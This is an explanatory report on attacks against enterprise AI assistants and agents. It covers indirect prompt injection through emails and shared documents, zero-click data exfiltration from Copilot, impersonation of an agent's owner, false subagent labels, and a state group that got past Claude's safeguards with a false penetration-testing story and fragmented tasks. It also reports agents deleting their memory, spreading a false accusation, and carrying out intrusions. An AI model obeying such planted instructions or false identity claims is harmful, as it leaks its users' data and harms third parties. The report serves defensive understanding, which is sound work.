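# Insider and impostor manipulation of generative AI systems, and the protection of their data

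## How a generative AI system receives instructions and data

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images or code in response to a request. Most office assistants built this way run on a large language model, a program that continues the text it is given. A model with no access to email or files, and no way to send anything, can do a company little damage. Companies give it these connections because an assistant that cannot look up a contract is of limited use. Manipulating such a system means getting it to disclose data, or take an action, that the people responsible for the data have not allowed. Strangers, people pretending to be someone else, and employees in good standing all try this. What they can achieve depends on which parts of the system they can write to and which parts they can read.

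### One request, step by step

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, gives an office example. Alice asks an email assistant to draft a reply to Bob, who can affect the system only by sending her email. Suppose she also wants the assistant to add the meeting to her calendar.

Before Alice types anything, the company's developers have written a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation and sets out the assistant's purpose, tone and tools. Vendors use the term loosely. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, reserves "system" messages for OpenAI and leaves "developer" messages to the firm that builds the product. Most people use "system prompt" to mean the developer message. Users typically see neither message, and the developer may not know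 what OpenAI has put in the system message.

Alice's message comes next, and the application labels it "user". OpenAI also describes the user role as a "catch-all" for data that someone wants to give the model, so a report that a program pastes in can carry the same label as Alice's words.

The model's training ended before Bob wrote, so the software has to fetch his email and any other relevant material. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the version Bhatt and colleagues describe, the software has already indexed Alice's mailbox, including attachments, by turning each item into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It also turns Alice's request into a vector, picks the *k* nearest items (the designers choose *k*) and puts them before her prompt. The distance between two vectors does not reflect who wrote an item or whether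 it is true.

Microsoft calls supplying the model with such material "grounding". According to the company, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches mail, chats and documents through an interface called Microsoft Graph, and reaches only what the signed-in user is allowed to open. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the process into six stages: external sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, context assembly, generation, and response and remediation. They point out that an attacker who can influence the external content or the retrieval does not need to alter the model or the prompt that the user sees.

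The model then writes a draft. For Copilot, Microsoft lists further Graph lookups, compliance and privacy checks, and "command generation" before the draft reaches Alice's screen. Depending on the product, an assistant either shows Alice the draft and waits for her approval or sends it on her behalf.

To create the calendar entry, the model needs a tool, which is a program it can invoke. The model can only produce text, so it writes a message in a fixed format that names the calendar tool and gives the date and time. Ordinary software then stops the model, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation as a new message and starts the model again. This loop continues until the model signals that it has finished. A model in a loop like this is called an agent. Its tool calls turn text into actions, some of which, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard to undo.

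After responding, Copilot keeps Alice's prompt and the response in her chat history until she deletes them. Agents often also keep a memory of earlier context, past actions and intermediate results. *Security considerations for data in generative AI*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, notes that several agents may share one memory.

These stages, together with any training on company documents, make up the data pipeline. The people who can write to a stage often differ from those who can read from it.

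| Stage | Who can write to it | Who can read from it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model's vendor; the company's developers | The model; normally not the user |
| User message | Alice; any program that adds data to her message | The model; Alice |
| Mailbox and files open to search | Alice; colleagues with editing rights; anyone who can send her mail | Alice; colleagues with access to a shared file; the assistant when it works for her |
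| Assembled prompt | Everyone in the rows above, indirectly | The model; in principle, the firm that hosts it |
| Output | The model; the software that checks and edits the draft | Alice; Bob, once the reply goes out |
| Tool call and result | The model writes the call; the tool and its data sources supply the result | The tool's operator; the model |
| History, memory and logs | The application; any agent that shares the memory | Alice, for her own history; other agents; auditors |
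| Fine-tuning data | The staff who assemble it; the authors of the documents in it | Those staff; in part, anyone who can query the finished model |

Bob can write to Alice's mailbox, and he will read the reply. In between, the assistant works with Alice's permissions, which are far wider than his.

### One sequence of tokens

The table shows the stages separately, but the model receives their text together. Before each response, software joins the system prompt, Alice's message, the retrieved mail and any tool results into a single sequence, then splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The text in this sequence is the model's context.

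OpenAI's guide to its harmony format shows how its gpt-oss models receive a conversation as a single sequence of numbered tokens. Each message starts with token 200006, followed by a header with the sender's role, token 200008, the text, and token 200007, which ends the message. The next message follows immediately. Roles and text are encoded as tokens too. The word "assistant" in a header is 173781, and in the guide's sample data the answer "2 + 2 = 4." is 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13. When a weather tool returns a temperature, its reply is added to the same sequence, after the developer's instructions and under a header with the tool's name.

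OpenAI trains its models to rank messages by the labels they carry. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Under the Model Spec, tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. The models learn this ranking in training, and no software inside them enforces it. OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

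The application sets the role labels, so a label is a fair record of the channel through which a text arrived, but it does not identify the author. If a mail tool fetches one email from Bob and another from Alice's manager, both correctly arrive under the tool's name. Even the model's own past turns can be edited, because developers who use OpenAI's programming interface can submit "assistant" messages that no model wrote. In such an application, the model also cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

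David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions, and that there is only ever a "next token". He contrasts this with databases, where a programmer can submit a query in a form that stops the engine from ever treating a customer's input as a command. His claim slightly overstates how models behave, since role labels do change what a trained model does. But he is right that nobody can guarantee a model will keep data and instructions separate, and this is why prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, is possible.

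### Company data in the weights

The context lasts for one response, apart from the stored copies. Fine-tuning has a more durable effect. In fine-tuning, a company continues training a finished model on the company's own documents, such as internal code or house templates. Each round of training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts those documents better. The model then needs less background in each prompt, which makes it cheaper to run.

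Training combines documents that had different permitted readers. Bhatt and colleagues give the case of a model whose training set includes the personnel department's pay policies. An employee from another department who asks the model about pay may learn the substance of a file that he has no right to open. The model can reveal the policy by paraphrasing it, even if it has not memorised any sentence word for word. The file's list of permitted readers does not carry over to the facts that training blended into the model's weights.

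Ordinary use of an assistant need not lead to this. Microsoft states that it does not train its foundation models on prompts, responses or the data that Copilot accesses through Microsoft Graph. Fine-tuning a model on company files requires a separate decision.

### Basic security terms

Authentication establishes who a party is. Alice enters her password and confirms the sign-in on her phone, and Copilot relies on whatever multifactor sign-in her company has set up. Authorisation determines what that party may read or do. Once Alice has signed in, she may open the sales forecast but not the payroll. An access control list (ACL) records these permissions for a given item. The forecast's ACL might name Alice and the finance group, and anyone not on it gets an error message. Microsoft explains that companies can also attach an ACL to outside data when they connect it to Copilot.

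The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *least privilege* calls for restricting users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", to the minimum that their tasks require. An assistant is such a process. If its job is to book meetings, it should be able to add entries to Alice's calendar but not delete her mail. Copilot follows the rule that the assistant may open whatever Alice may open. This rule prevents it from exceeding her rights but doesn't limit it to the minimum for the task. For example, the assistant may have access to ten years of Alice's mail when it needs only one thread to reply to Bob.

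Confidentiality means that only permitted people learn a piece of information. It fails when the payroll table turns up in a letter to a supplier. Integrity means that data and actions stay as permitted people made or intended them. It fails when someone changes the supplier's bank details in the company's records without permission. Xu and colleagues count an attack on a RAG system as an attack on integrity whenever it pushes the system to produce, retrieve or act on content the attacker chose. A data store can protect confidentiality well but integrity badly. For example, only Alice can read her inbox, but anyone who has her address can add to it.

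### Outsider, impostor, insider

This report sorts attackers by whether their identity is genuine and whether their access is granted. An identity is genuine if the person is who they claim to be and has the role and purpose they claim. Access is granted if the company has given this person the permission they are using.

An outsider has no account or permission in the system and can only supply content that the system may read. Bob is an outsider when he writes under his own name, because he has a genuine identity but no access. An impostor gains compliance through a false claim about identity, role or purpose, whether or not they have access. If Bob signs his email with the name of Alice's chief executive and gets an answer because of that name, he has become an impostor. An insider has a genuine identity and access, but uses that access for an unauthorised purpose. Honest employees also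 have a genuine identity and access, so these two criteria help to classify attackers but not to find them.

Someone using a stolen account looks at first like an insider. A thief who signs in with Alice's password gets through every access control list (ACL) that includes Alice. But the thief is an impostor, because the company granted that access to Alice and the thief only claims to be her. The answer to the second question seems to be yes because the software checks the account, when the question should apply to the person. Permission checks after sign-in will not expose the thief, but they do limit the thief to what Alice could have opened.

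Someone who gets a job under a false name is harder to classify. The company deliberately issued the account to this person, so the account is not stolen. Multifactor sign-in does not help, because it confirms only that the person signing in is the one who enrolled. The person is still an impostor by the definition, because the company granted access on the basis of a false identity. From the first working day, though, the new employee has the same access as any insider, and the measures that restrain insiders are the ones that apply, so the case could reasonably be classed under insiders. Calling it imposture shows that the check that failed was the one at hiring.

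The last case is an employee who may read the customer list and sells it. The seller is an insider, because the second question has to be about the permission on record. An ACL records who may read or change a file, but not for what purpose. The employer did not allow anyone to read the list in order to sell it, but if that meant the seller lacked permission, every insider would fail the second question and the category would be empty.

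The same employee might also falsely tell the assistant that the export is for the annual audit. Whether this makes the employee an impostor depends on whether the lie changed the assistant's response. If the employee's permissions were enough to get the list anyway, the employee is still an insider. If the assistant would have refused without the lie, the employee obtained the list as an impostor, even while using a real name and a valid account.

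## Outsiders who plant instructions in content the system reads

Bob's means of attacking Alice's assistant is prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. The attack has a direct and an indirect form.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker uses the system himself. Joshua Wright, a penetration tester, gives an example in TechTarget's *Prompt injection attacks*. Chris Bakke told a car dealer's chatbot to agree with whatever a customer said and to call every answer legally binding. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. Wright was unimpressed because he didn't expect the dealer to honour the sale, but cases like Vanna.AI changed his mind. Vanna.AI turns questions about a database into Python code and runs that code on a server. The researcher Tong Liu found a way to word a question so that the code gave him access to the server.

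In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that a model reads for someone else. David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant who hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve it. The applicant can do this without access to the recruiting software, simply by submitting his CV as the company invited him to do.

### The confused deputy

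This pattern is older than language models. Norm Hardy described it in 1988 in a paper called *The Confused Deputy*. In his example, many customers shared a computer with a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. Customers could choose the file where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one of them chose the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

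A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges induces to use them on their behalf. Hardy's compiler had no bug in the usual sense, but it got its permission from the operator and the file name from the customer, and the system had no record of which permission was meant for which request. Hardy's remedy was to make the customer supply the permission along with the file name, so that a customer who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file couldn't get the compiler to do it.

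Alice's assistant is also a deputy, since it works with her permissions while it reads Bob's text. David C recommends thinking of prompt injection this way, but he sees a large difference between a classical confused deputy, which engineers can repair, and a language model, which he calls "inherently confusable". The compiler received the file name in a separate field, so the system could have tied a permission to it. When a model writes a search query or a draft, the output carries no record of whose sentence prompted it.

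### Why SQL injection has a cure

Many engineers compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases that goes back to the 1990s. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. A poorly written website pastes a visitor's input directly into an SQL query. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL in a name field, the database runs it, and the visitor may be able to read or change everything in the database.

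Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the command with a placeholder in it, for example `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?`, and sends the visitor's input separately. The database determines the operation from the command alone, then puts the input in place of the question mark. If the input contains SQL, the database searches for a customer whose name matches that text and finds none. The database doesn't need to detect the attack, and rewording the attack doesn't help. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, but only after a decade of leaks pushed developers towards safer defaults.

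A prompt has no equivalent of the question mark. Developers can put tags around Bob's email or train the model to give it less weight. David C expects such measures to make attacks harder, but he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

The task itself also creates a difficulty, because Alice's assistant, unlike a database storing a customer's name, has to act on what the text means. Bob is asking for a meeting in his email, and Alice wants to answer him. A rule that the model must ignore every request in an email would make it useless for drafting replies.

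An experiment from 2026 supports David C's view that models don't keep data and instructions apart. *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, a collection on the programmer Willison's blog, describes work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on how models tell apart the roles in a conversation. The researchers added text in the style of a model's private reasoning to requests the model should refuse. The text arrived under the user's label, but models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to treat it as their own thinking and complied. When the researchers reworded the text to remove the style but keep the meaning, the attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The label was correct in both versions, so it cannot explain the difference. These were direct attacks, but an email from Bob also reaches the model as text under a label.

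### A revenue figure in a meeting date

Bhatt and colleagues describe an indirect attack on Alice's email assistant. Bob emails Alice to ask her to suggest a day to meet. His email also contains an instruction she cannot see, perhaps in white letters on a white background or in invisible Unicode characters. The instruction is for the assistant to look up the revenue of Project X, in millions, and propose the day of the month that matches the number.

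Alice asks for a draft reply to Bob. The assistant uses both her request and Bob's email to search her mailbox for related items. Because the hidden sentence in Bob's email mentions Project X's revenue, the search returns an item that gives the figure as $7 million. So far, Bob's text has only influenced the search, and the model hasn't followed any instruction in it.

The model now has the figure and the hidden sentence in its context, and it drafts a friendly reply that proposes 7 May. Alice reads, approves and sends the draft, and Bob learns the revenue. He learns it sooner if she has set the assistant to send replies without her approval.

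Alice's review fails because nothing in the draft looks wrong. It names no project and contains no sum of money, and Bob visibly asked for a date. To see the leak, she would have to know that the assistant had looked up the revenue and have read the hidden sentence that gives the date its second meaning. An automatic filter that searches outgoing mail for confidential figures would also miss the leak, since "7 May" isn't one. Alice could still spoil the attack by accident. If she is busy on the 7th and changes the date to the 12th, Bob gets the wrong revenue and has no way of knowing.

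This route carries very little data. A day of the month can take at most 31 values, and a day and month together can take 366. That is enough to reveal a rounded revenue figure or whether a merger is going ahead, but Bob would need a very long correspondence to get the text of a contract.

Bhatt and colleagues stress that the hidden request would be unremarkable from another sender. Alice's manager might well email her to ask for Project X's revenue. But Bob isn't allowed to see the answer, and a check of his permissions can establish that without judging the wording of his email.

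They also describe a version in which Bob hides his instruction in a shared document that he can edit. When Alice later asks the assistant to improve the text, the assistant draws on files that only she can open. Bob then reads the result in the document, without needing a reply from her.

Their account is an illustration and includes no success rate. The attack works only if the search returns the right item and the model follows the hidden sentence. If either step fails, Alice probably gets an ordinary draft, and Bob can try again later.

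### EchoLeak and its successors

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Labs found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, that let an email make Microsoft 365 Copilot give away private data. They told Microsoft at the time and published the details on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

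The attacker's email sits in the mailbox until a user asks Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. The instructions in the email then get Copilot to put private data from its context into a web address. A web address can contain extra text after the server's name, and whoever runs the server can read that text in its logs. Willison (2025) explains the theft using a link that the user clicks. An image is worse because a browser normally requests the image's address as soon as it displays the page, so the user doesn't have to click anything.

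Microsoft already screened incoming content for injected prompts and filtered links and images out of Copilot's answers. According to SiliconANGLE, the email got past the screening, and the attackers' links and images got past the filter because they used a less common notation that puts the address in a separate place from the link.

Unlike Bob's meeting date, which carried one number and needed Alice's approval, EchoLeak could carry whole passages without anyone's approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes it as a critical flaw that exposed any data in Copilot's context. The researchers claimed it was the first "zero-click" AI vulnerability, meaning the victim doesn't have to open or click anything. Willison saw it as an extended version of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products. He calls the conditions for the attack the "lethal trifecta": access to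 private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send data out.

On 3 December 2026 the same team, now called Cato AI Labs, announced three more zero-click attacks on Copilot (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). Antipov (2026) gives the details in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email"). All three attacks begin as EchoLeak did, with an email that Copilot retrieves while handling an ordinary request, but they differ in how the data gets out.

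The first attack, CVE-2026-124115, sent the data through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The user's browser loaded an image from Copilot's answer, and Microsoft's servers passed the data on to an outside address. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes an earlier attack from 2026 that used a similar route, in which the victim first had to click a prepared link.

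The second, CVE-2026-124132, used Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files that Copilot created. Microsoft's servers process such files in the background after saving them, and in the researchers' tests this processing sent the data out between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, without the user having to open the file. The third, CVE-2026-78501, broke the isolation of the environment where Copilot runs code, although Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves it. This flaw has a severity score of 8.6 out of 10.

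Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed the last of them on 15 November. Cato sells protection against attacks of this kind, so it has an interest in publicising them, but Microsoft's fixes are strong evidence that the flaws were real. As of 3 December, Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

Antipov notes that Microsoft had changed Copilot's defences since EchoLeak, but Copilot could still treat instructions from an untrusted source as part of its task. Microsoft had also given it new abilities, such as producing files, and each one added a possible way for data to leave. This is roughly what one would expect if David C is right. Engineers can permanently block a particular route for data to leave, but so far they have not found a permanent way to stop these systems from following planted instructions.

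An attacker may also want to change documents rather than read them. Willison describes an attack on Copilot in Word, published by Håkon Måløy in July 2026, that spreads from file to file. The attacker hides instructions in a document that someone later uses as source material for a new one. Copilot alters the new document as instructed and copies the hidden instructions into it, so it can infect other documents even after the original is gone. Microsoft had 144 days' notice before publication, and Willison found no fix for the whole class of attack.

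The attacks on Copilot were demonstrations by researchers, but Cline, a coding assistant with its source code on GitHub, was the target of a real attack. Its developers had set up an agent to sort problem reports, which anyone could submit. The researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could make this agent install any program by putting instructions in a report's title. The agent couldn't access the passwords for publishing new versions of Cline, but it shared a store of temporary files with software that could. The attacker's program could leave a file there for that software to load. Khan told the developers, but they didn't act quickly enough, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version of Cline. The attacker used it only to install OpenClaw, a personal assistant.

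### Emails that look like office business

Newer models are much harder to manipulate with a plain command. Willison reports a public contest in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and try to get it to reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in about 6,000 attempts. But Irarrázaval had an advantage over Alice. He could forbid his assistant to reveal one particular file in response to any email, while Alice's assistant has to discuss revenue with some of the people who write to her.

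Anthropic commissioned a more systematic test from the firm Trajectory Labs. Using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, the testers made 720 attempts at indirect injection against three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A second model checked each action before it ran. None of the attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this result would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4%. They weren't fully independent, since many shared a scenario, and a determined attacker would look for a scenario outside the 72. Willison asked for independent confirmation. Later in August, the researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate for an attack on the same tool. His attack got the tool to run harmless-looking code that loaded a malicious file, so it didn't rely on the model obeying planted instructions.

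Attackers have adapted to stronger models. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how early attackers could simply add a command to a Wikipedia article and wait for an agent to read it. The most effective attacks OpenAI now sees look more like the tricks people play on employees.

OpenAI gives the example of an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring and lists some tasks, most of them plausible and harmless, such as finishing job descriptions and checking budgets with the finance department. One task is to find an employee's name and address in another email. Further down, the email says that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to process employee profiles, and it asks the assistant to submit these details to a "compliance validation system" at an outside address.

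The attack worked in 50% of tests, but the user's request suited it well. The user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails in depth and check every source that might have information about the process for new employees, so looking up an employee and consulting an outside system could seem like part of the task. A narrower request might have produced a much lower rate, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests. The figure also comes from 2025, before the models in Anthropic's test existed.

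Bob had to hide his sentence from Alice because she would have found it strange. The restructuring email could be left visible, since a busy employee might skim it and see only routine work. OpenAI reports that filters which try to separate injected prompts from ordinary input usually miss fully developed attacks like this, because detecting them amounts to detecting a lie. The email contains a lie because nobody had authorised the assistant to send employee data anywhere, so an outsider who sends such an email is also an impostor.

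## Impostors who lie about their identity or purpose

The restructuring email relied on a lie about authority, but Bob can lie in other ways. He can sign a message with the name of Alice's chief executive and hope that her assistant accepts the signature as proof of who sent it. He can exploit a weak login so that the software records him as the chief executive. Or he can write under his own name, or no name, and lie only about why he wants the information.

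These lies need different defences. A model that sees only a name in a message needs better evidence of who wrote it. If the software has recorded the wrong user, better training won't help, because the model has received false information from a source it should be able to rely on. A login page can't establish what Bob will do with an answer.

### A copied display name

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave twenty AI researchers access to a group of agents for two weeks and encouraged them to try to break the agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the personal assistant that the attacker in the Cline case installed. Each agent had its own virtual machine and accounts for email and the chat service Discord. It could run commands on its machine and edit any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change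 its permissions.

Ash, an agent running on the model Kimi K2.5, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher kept asking Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Changing a display name on Discord doesn't change the user ID. Ash noticed that the ID belonged to the person it had just refused and refused again.

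The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash, still as "Chris". This channel had no history, so the model's context held neither the earlier refusals nor the messages that linked this ID to someone else. Ash relied on the display name and the tone of the messages, and complied. It began to shut down its system and deleted the files that stored its memory, tool settings and records of past conversations. It also accepted a new name and a new administrator.

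Ash had not compared the user ID with Chris's. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's permanent instructions, which the software adds to the context in every channel. They call this a partial fix because it depends on Discord. An agent that also takes requests by email or through other services may not have an equally stable ID to check there.

After the two weeks, Shapira used the same trick to harm someone other than the owner. Posing as Chris, she told Ash that a man called "Haman Harasha" was planning to hurt Chris and all Jews, and that Ash should warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes participants were asking Shapira about the message. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but an unrelated account suspension prevented this.

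The study consists of single cases and gives no success rates. Several researchers had tried to pose as an owner and failed before one of them thought of the private channel. The agents also did well against cruder claims. One refused more than 14 requests that came with fake administrator tags or fake commands to switch off its safety settings. The display name may have worked better because people go by display names every day, whereas fake tags are a well-known trick.

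Two other agents, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and belonged to a researcher called Andy. A colleague emailed them from his own address, claimed to be Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents refused to believe him. To check, they messaged Andy's Discord account and received the reply "I am still me, your creator". They took this as proof, but a thief in control of the account would have written the same thing. They also counted each other's agreement as confirmation, although both were relying on that one account.

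The colleague offered to send a photograph or answer personal questions. Doug declined because someone who chooses the test can choose one he will pass. Doug and Mira reached the right answer. Shapira and colleagues find Doug's reasoning sound, but they point out that it would also shut out a real owner who had lost his accounts.

### False labels between agents

Agents also rely on names when they deal with each other. In larger systems, an agent called the orchestrator assigns parts of a job to other agents, called subagents. It chooses them from a list that describes each one, for example by the model it runs on. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker falsifies the list.

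The researchers built 30 scenarios, each with a concrete danger. In one, a user asks for more disk space, and an installed cleaning script turns out to delete every cache directory. The orchestrator has four subagents. Three work for the user, and one has a secret instruction to ignore the danger, carry out the attack or seek more control. The orchestrator can't change any files itself, so any damage has to come from a subagent it picked.

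The researchers varied the labels in seven ways by hiding them, showing the true ones, or swapping them. A label could give the subagent's model, its tier (top model or cheaper version), or its family (whether it came from the same line of models as the orchestrator). Combining these seven variations with the three secret instructions and three rules on how many subagents to consult produced 63 tasks per scenario and 1,890 in total. The researchers ran every task on 16 systems, and 27,826 of the 30,240 runs were valid.

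With true family labels, the orchestrator obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks. When the labels were reversed, so that an outside model appeared to be a relative and a relative appeared to be an outsider, it obtained that response in 74.6%. The false labels had a much smaller effect on whether the orchestrator acted on the risky response, which it did in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed labels.

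Mao and colleagues attribute such shifts to the label alone. But in their side-by-side examples, the group of models behind the labels changes along with the label, so some of the difference could come from the change of group.

They put more weight on how often the orchestrator followed the risky advice after a second subagent contradicted it. This happened in 72.0% of cases on average, and in at least 48% in every system. The figure includes runs with both true and false labels, so it measures how firmly an orchestrator sticks with a subagent it has chosen, whatever the reason for the choice. Contradictions were also fairly rare, with none in 73.2% of tasks when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult.

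Mao and colleagues tried to counter false labels by proving that labels were true, but the harm score rose in all three software environments they tested with one orchestrator, MiniMax M3. The increase was large in OpenCode, from 17.6 to 24.1, and tiny in OpenClaw, from 16.7 to 16.9. They attribute the increase to proven labels being more credible. The proof covers which model a subagent runs on, but the danger in these tasks comes from the secret instruction, which a genuine member of the orchestrator's model family can also have.

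Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures, but the harm score still rose slightly in two of the three environments, from 17.6 to 18.1 and from 20.6 to 22.1. Hiding labels looks like the better of the two remedies, although neither reliably reduced the damage and the test covered only one orchestrator.

### A false identity that the software accepts

Ash had to judge for itself who was writing. Most company systems use login software to check this and pass the result to the model. ServiceNow's platform, which employees use to order hardware or report computer problems, works this way. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found that a person with no account could act as any user of a customer's ServiceNow system. He called the flaw BodySnatcher.

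Employees can reach ServiceNow's chatbot from outside services such as Slack. When a message comes in this way, the software must check that it came from an approved service and work out which employee sent it. It checks the service by requiring a secret, which works like a password. It then links the sender to a ServiceNow account, and the chatbot acts with that account's permissions.

When ServiceNow opened this route to AI agents, it made one mistake in checking the calling service and another in checking the user. It shipped the same secret to every customer, so anyone who learned it could pose as an approved service at any company where the feature was active. A caller who presented the secret could then act for a user by giving only that user's email address, with no password or second factor.

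An email address identifies Alice, but it can't prove that she sent a message, because everyone she writes to knows it. Giving each customer a different secret would have made the attack harder but wouldn't have fixed this problem, because a secret authenticates only the service that sends a message, not the employee. AppOmni therefore recommends asking for a second factor whenever the software links an outside sender to an account. ServiceNow's customers may well have required one on their normal sign-in page, but the attacker never had to use that page.

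Costello considers the false identity alone a fairly small risk. The older chatbot could only follow workflows that a developer had defined in advance, and the worst he could do through it was send a misleading message to support staff in someone else's name. The flaw became critical because an impostor could also start AI agents the same way. ServiceNow supplied one agent that could create records in any table of a customer's system, and Costello showed that an impostor could use it to obtain an administrator account. The agent asked the user for confirmation before making changes, but the software treated the impostor as the user, so the impostor could confirm them.

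This attack would have worked even against a model that could detect every lie in a message. The software had identified the impostor as an administrator, and an agent should create an account when an administrator asks for one. Permission checks would have limited the impostor to the victim's own rights, as with the thief who had Alice's password, but an administrator's rights are very wide.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later ServiceNow changed the secret, removed the powerful agent, and gave updates to customers who run the software themselves. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, appeared on 12 January and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Two days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a note that it knew of no exploitation. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports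 that ServiceNow also had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw before the fix. An impostor's actions could still have been easy to overlook, because they would have run under the victim's identity.

AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The company also sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents, so this claim calls for some caution. Its warning that customers may have built the same mistake into their own integrations is more useful, because replacing one secret does not protect another system that accepts an email address as proof of identity.

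### A false purpose

An impostor can tell the third lie without using someone else's name or breaking into an account. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that was using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to the Chinese state and calls the group GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

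Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning a network to breaking into it. In one case, Claude searched a technology company's databases and sorted the results by their value to an intelligence service.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. To get around the training, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be using Claude for defensive tests. The story was plausible because companies do pay outsiders, called penetration testers, to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. These testers scan networks and try passwords as real attackers do, and GTG-1002 relied mostly on their standard open-source tools. A test is legitimate when the system's owner has permitted it, and a model can't confirm that permission from the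 text of a request.

The operators also built a program that broke each attack into small technical tasks and gave these to separate instances of Claude. One might scan a network while another checked whether a set of passwords worked. The program kept track of the whole attack, and each instance received a task that looked legitimate in isolation. This made the cover story easier to maintain, because a request to check some passwords fits a security test far better than a plan to steal from 30 organisations. Anthropic's report doesn't quote the prompts or count refusals, so it is impossible to tell how much the cover story helped the operators and how much dividing the work did.

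The operators lied about both their employer and their purpose, but the lie about purpose would have worked on its own. Someone who really worked for a security firm could have claimed permission that the target never gave, and Claude would have had no better way to check that claim.

*Agents of Chaos* describes how Shapira, using her own name, separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file after some ordinary conversation about research. Doug refused, while Mira complied and later explained that it had trusted the research context. Both agents ran on the same model and had the same owner. When they discussed what had happened, Doug described Shapira's approach as social engineering, and Mira stopped complying with such requests. The different responses suggest that a model's judgement of someone's purpose can depend on small differences in the conversation, though one pair of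 responses isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

Anthropic eventually caught GTG-1002 because its activity went on for so long. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which no human tester could do by hand. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying the victims. This kind of detection relies on users' behaviour over time, not on what they say about themselves, but here it came after some of the intrusions had succeeded.

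Claude's errors also hindered the group. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, so potential victims can't rely on them to hinder attacks.

### Access tied to a verified identity

A year later, the available models were considerably more dangerous. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is the first OpenAI model to reach the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety policy. Under the right conditions, it can find and exploit unknown security flaws without human oversight. OpenAI could train such a model to refuse anything that resembles hacking, but it would then also refuse people who defend networks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders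 were already facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

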